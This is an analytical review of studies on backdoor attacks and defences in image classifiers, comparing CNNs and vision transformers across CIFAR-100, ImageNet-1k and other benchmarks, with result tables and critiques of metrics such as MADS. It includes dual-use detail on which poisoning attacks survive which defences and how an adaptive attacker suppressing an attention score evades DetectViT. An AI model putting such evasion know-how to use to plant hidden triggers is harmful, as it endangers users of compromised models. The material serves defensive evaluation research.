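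The models' starting weights may explain this reversal. A small set of clean images can be enough to fine-tune a network that can already distinguish the classes, but far too small to train one from random weights. The ImageNet models probably started from pre-trained weights, since training a ViT-B/16 from scratch would be hard to finish within the study's limit of 10 to 24 hours. If so, Metasift's success also depends on those weights being clean.

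On ImageNet-1k, NAD has an average ASR of 50.0% but an accuracy of only 0.1%, which is what a model scores if it gives every image the same label. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise, so the average probably means that half of the models always chose the target, not that the backdoor is partly effective. The average ASR is also 50.0% for models trained without any poison. With 1,000 classes, it is very unlikely that half of the models would settle on the target by chance. One possible cause is a numerical failure, because common software returns the first class when all of a model's scores are invalid numbers, and the first class is a common choice of target.

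The datasets also differ in how many attacks worked. AdvDoor and Narcissus had average ASRs below 6% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1k, even with no defence. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which the defences faced five working attacks.

### Results on the ViT-B/16

The effectiveness of Trap and Replace depends heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to about 7% on the DenseNet-121, with about 63% accuracy. On the ViT-B/16, accuracy stays fairly high, but the ASR falls only to about 51%. On MNIST, many defences preserve the CNNs' accuracy but greatly reduce the ViT's. On ImageNet-1k, however, Metasift works best on the ViT, with high accuracy and an ASR near zero.

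Abad and colleagues conclude that many defences depend on the architecture. However, these CIFAR-100 results show that the models already differed before any defence. The last four columns give the ASR, averaged over poisoning rates.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | BadNets | Blended | Narcissus | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.09% | 99.33% | 49.62% | 82.39% | 45.29% |
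| ResNet-18 | 76.87% | 97.41% | 51.24% | 83.96% | 47.87% |
| VGG-19 | 72.44% | 98.04% | 37.02% | 61.29% | 34.15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.09% | 98.93% | 99.46% | 47.19% | 45.50% |

The Blended attack succeeds on almost every image with the ViT, but on only about a third to a half of images with the CNNs. A defence that leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 37% has therefore removed most of the Blended backdoor from the ViT but none of it from the VGG-19.

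The ViT's 91% accuracy suggests that it was pre-trained on a much larger dataset, while the CNNs' scores are typical of training from scratch. Pre-training may therefore explain part of the gaps between them.

Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. They didn't repeat the ViT runs this way, so it's unclear whether those results vary as much. The baselines also vary. The ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-1k was 57.72% without an attack and about 64–65% with one, although a backdoor shouldn't make a model more accurate.

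### A score for consistency

To measure how much a defence's results change between datasets, Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment $e$, meaning one combination of the other settings, they take the ASR on every dataset $i$ and calculate the mean, $\mu_e$. MADS is the average distance from that mean over all $E$ experiments and $|D|$ datasets:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|.$$

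If a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 20% and 95% on three datasets, the mean is 40%. The ASRs differ from the mean by 35, 20 and 55 percentage points, so the MADS for this experiment is the average of those differences, 110/3, or about 36.7.

A defence can have a low MADS and still perform badly, because the score measures only how consistent the ASR is. A defence that leaves an ASR of 95% on every dataset scores zero, the best possible value. MADS also does not account for clean accuracy, so a defence scores zero if it damages every model so badly that it always predicts the same non-target class, which makes the ASR 0% everywhere.

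In the study, Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero. But I-BAU left the ImageNet models with 1–2% accuracy, and Trap and Replace left them with 12–15%. PDB failed on ImageNet-1k, so its score compares only MNIST with CIFAR-100.

MADS also depends on how well the attack works without a defence. On the ResNet-18, Blended has average ASRs of 100%, 51.24% and 84.67% on the three datasets, so using no defence would give a MADS of 18.3. On the ViT-B/16, where Blended works well on all three datasets, it would be 4.0. Researchers could reduce both problems by calculating MADS from the share of the original ASR that a defence removes, and by reporting clean accuracy next to it.

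### What the experiments can't settle

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. A learning rate chosen for CIFAR-10 can ruin an ImageNet model that a smaller rate would have repaired. They consider defaults the only fair and realistic choice because a defender doesn't know the attack. But a defender can measure clean accuracy, and would change the settings after seeing it fall to 0.1%. The ImageNet failures therefore show only that the defaults don't carry over, and the defences might still work with other settings.

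The 15 or 16 defences are also a small sample of the 183. Abad and colleagues chose only methods whose code ran, and favoured those from 2022 to 2024. None of the five attacks was designed to defeat a particular defence.

Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN were tested separately, as detectors, on ten poisoned models. They detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed Narcissus, and on average they did slightly better on the ResNet-18. With ten models, the margin of error at a 50% detection rate is about ±31 percentage points, so this slight advantage could be due to chance.

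From these results, they recommend that researchers:

- choose datasets, models and attacks of different kinds instead of simply testing more of them
- give every method in a comparison the same amount of tuning
- report running time and what the defence does to a clean model
- repeat each experiment and report the average and standard deviation
- test an attacker who knows about the defence
- maintain a public list of baseline results that every new paper reports.

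Some of this advice is hard to follow because it requires a lot of computing time. Repeating each of the study's runs ten times, for example, would increase the total from 170 days to more than four and a half years.

### A larger study without ViTs

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 methods for repairing backdoored models. They used eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), four CNNs and three poisoning rates, which gives 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario, they gave the defender three amounts of clean data and repeated the test with ten random selections of images.

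The full grid would have 138,240 runs. The study ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, because the method needs more computation when there are more classes. That lowers the total to 132,480 runs. The study reports 122,236, so about 8% are missing.

The experiments give the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. At 100 per class, the defender has 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, equal to 2% of the training set's size, and 20,000 on Tiny ImageNet, equal to 20%. A defence could therefore look better on Tiny ImageNet partly because it has more clean data to work with.

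Both studies found that the same defence can perform very differently across settings. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because they have no datasets in common and share only three defences (NAD, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse). Dunnett and colleagues also found that most newer methods don't substantially improve on two early ones. The CIFAR-100 results of Abad and colleagues fit this, since NAD (2021) does about as well as PDB (2024).

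Dunnett and colleagues didn't test ImageNet-1k or any ViT, so their study can't confirm that most defences fail on ImageNet or that defences work differently on ViTs.

### Whether CNN defences weaken on ViTs

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that defences which work well on CNNs are much less effective on ViTs. They cite BackdoorBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard for this claim and don't test it themselves.

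Defence results are likely to change when the model is a ViT, because many of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues describe act on parts that a standard ViT doesn't have. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes filters from the last convolutional layer, and BNP relies on batch normalisation. Such methods need a redesign before they can run on a ViT.

The experimental results from Trap and Replace and those on MNIST support the claim, but Metasift's ImageNet results go against it. BackdoorBench's small ViT test is hard to interpret because it ran the defences with their CNN settings.

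Adapting a defence may also restore its effectiveness. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch is convolutional for CNNs and consists of six transformer blocks for ViTs. Against BadNets on three sizes of ViT, the transformer version lowered the ASR to about 1% or less with little loss of accuracy.

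This may have been an easy case, because the attacker fine-tuned a clean pre-trained model, which the researchers suggest keeps the backdoor separate from the model's normal knowledge from the start. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack failed on the two smaller ViTs, so any defence tested on them would have seemed to work perfectly, and the researchers had to raise the rate to 10%.

Karayalçin and colleagues had similar trouble with BackdoorBench's downloadable ViT-B/16 models. At a 1% poisoning rate, some reached only about 40–70% ASR. They excluded the low-frequency attack, which hides its trigger in the image's low spatial frequencies, because its ASR stayed below 5% on every available ViT.

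Their own experiments show that removing a backdoor from a ViT is possible in principle. They took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations. This gives a single direction that represents the trigger, and they then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything in that direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each affected weight matrix $W$ becomes

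$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{T} W.$$

The results cover 33 models whose ASR was at least 90% before the edit:

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The high CIFAR-100 average comes from the Blended attack, since every other attack fell below 5%. This method isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the trigger. But the results suggest that finding the backdoor is the hard part on a ViT, and that it can be removed without damaging the model.

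Studies of ViT backdoors often change other things along with the architecture, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, report that a trigger still works on a ViT when the attacker moves it to a neighbouring patch, while on a CNN its success depends heavily on position. But their CNN had five layers and used 32×32 CIFAR-10 images with a 3×3 trigger, while their ViT was pre-trained and used 224×224 ImageNet images with a 16×16 trigger. Self-attention may explain the difference, as they argue, but so could pre-training, depth or resolution.

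### Defences designed for ViTs

Some defences use properties of ViTs that CNNs lack. Subramanya and colleagues found that methods for explaining a model's decision highlight the trigger on ViTs but not on CNNs. Their defence covers the highlighted area before the model classifies the image. Doan and colleagues remove or shuffle patches and check how the prediction changes, which differs between images with a trigger and clean ones.

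How well these defences work also depends on the dataset. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests one attack against the patch defence on six datasets. With the defence applied, the ASR was 72% and 73.5% on two versions of a flower dataset, 83.47% on CIFAR-10, 88.45% on Imagenette, 89.73% on CIFAR-100 and 90.67% on GTSRB. The attack's designers ran this test, so they had little reason to tune the defence. The defence lowered the ASR to below 41% against an attack that Doan and colleagues had designed themselves.

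*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers in the model's attention. Each layer of a ViT calculates attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. On a clean image, the heads focus on different places. A visible patch tends to draw them all to the same spot, while a faint overlay makes some heads focus narrowly and others spread their attention widely.

DetectViT has one score for each pattern. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention that the class token pays to each patch, in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, scaled to add up to 1. With $H$ heads per layer, the scores are

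$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_{\ell}\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)},a^{(\ell,h')}\big), \qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_{\ell}\,\mathrm{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a^{(\ell,h)}_i\log a^{(\ell,h)}_i\Big).$$

$S_{\text{cons}}$ is high when the heads attend to the same parts of the image, and $S_{\text{var}}$ is high when some heads are much more focused than others. The defender calculates both scores on 128 clean images from any source and sets each score's threshold three standard deviations above its mean. DetectViT flags an image if either score is over its threshold.

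Huang and colleagues compared it with five other detectors. Each cell shows the percentage of triggered images caught, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | BadViT (DeiT-T, Caltech-101) | TrojViT (DeiT-S, Tiny ImageNet) | BadCLIP (CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-1k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 77.95 / 61.86 | 55.00 / 51.76 | 99.20 / 39.52 |
| Scale-Up | 88.65 / 30.66 | 85.00 / 41.98 | 91.84 / 65.03 |
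| PatchProc (Doan and colleagues) | 90.61 / 18.42 | 87.60 / 21.44 | 86.97 / 26.78 |
| DeDe | 63.97 / 23.29 | 50.20 / 25.80 | 55.12 / 27.97 |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.79 / 9.73 | 5.00 / 10.84 | 93.24 / 16.88 |
| DetectViT | 100.00 / 1.58 | 90.80 / 5.94 | 100.00 / 0.17 |

Each column of the table has its own attack, model and dataset. DetectViT does worst against TrojViT, but all three change at once, so the table can't show whether the cause is the attack, the DeiT-S model or Tiny ImageNet's small, enlarged images. A fourth test, of an attack on an image-captioning system, uses another model and dataset.

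All the detectors in a column face the same conditions, so DetectViT does beat its rivals in each of these three cases. The gap is large enough to matter in practice. In the TrojViT test, 500 of the 10,000 images had a trigger. DetectViT would catch 454 of them and wrongly flag about 564 clean images, so 45% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 18% for PatchProc.

Huang and colleagues tested five more attacks in an appendix, which allows some controlled comparisons. They ran both the low-frequency and Label Consistent attacks on a ViT-S with Tiny ImageNet. PatchProc detected every triggered image from the low-frequency attack and none from Label Consistent, so whether a detector works can depend on the attack alone. They didn't run any attack on two datasets with the same model, so the effect of the dataset remains unknown.

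DeDe, a rival defence that looks for unusual internal features, caught none of the low-frequency triggered images. Huang and colleagues suggest that these images look much like clean ones inside the model, but the results also contradict this explanation. DeDe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.00. A detector that can't tell the two apart scores about 0.5, so DeDe separated them perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round.

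Even the source of the 128 clean images affects DetectViT's false alarm rate. In the BadCLIP test, DetectViT wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean images when the 128 came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 8.52% when they were pictures of food. The main results use iNaturalist, which gave the lowest false alarm rate of seven sources for both BadViT and BadCLIP. With any of the seven sources, DetectViT still had fewer false alarms than every rival in those two tests.

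Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep the two scores low. The results only partly support their conclusion that an attacker can't hide these signs without destroying the attack. When the attacker suppressed $S_{\text{var}}$ in the image-captioning test, DetectViT caught none of the triggered images. The attack still worked on 35% of them, down from 99%, and caption quality on clean images barely changed.
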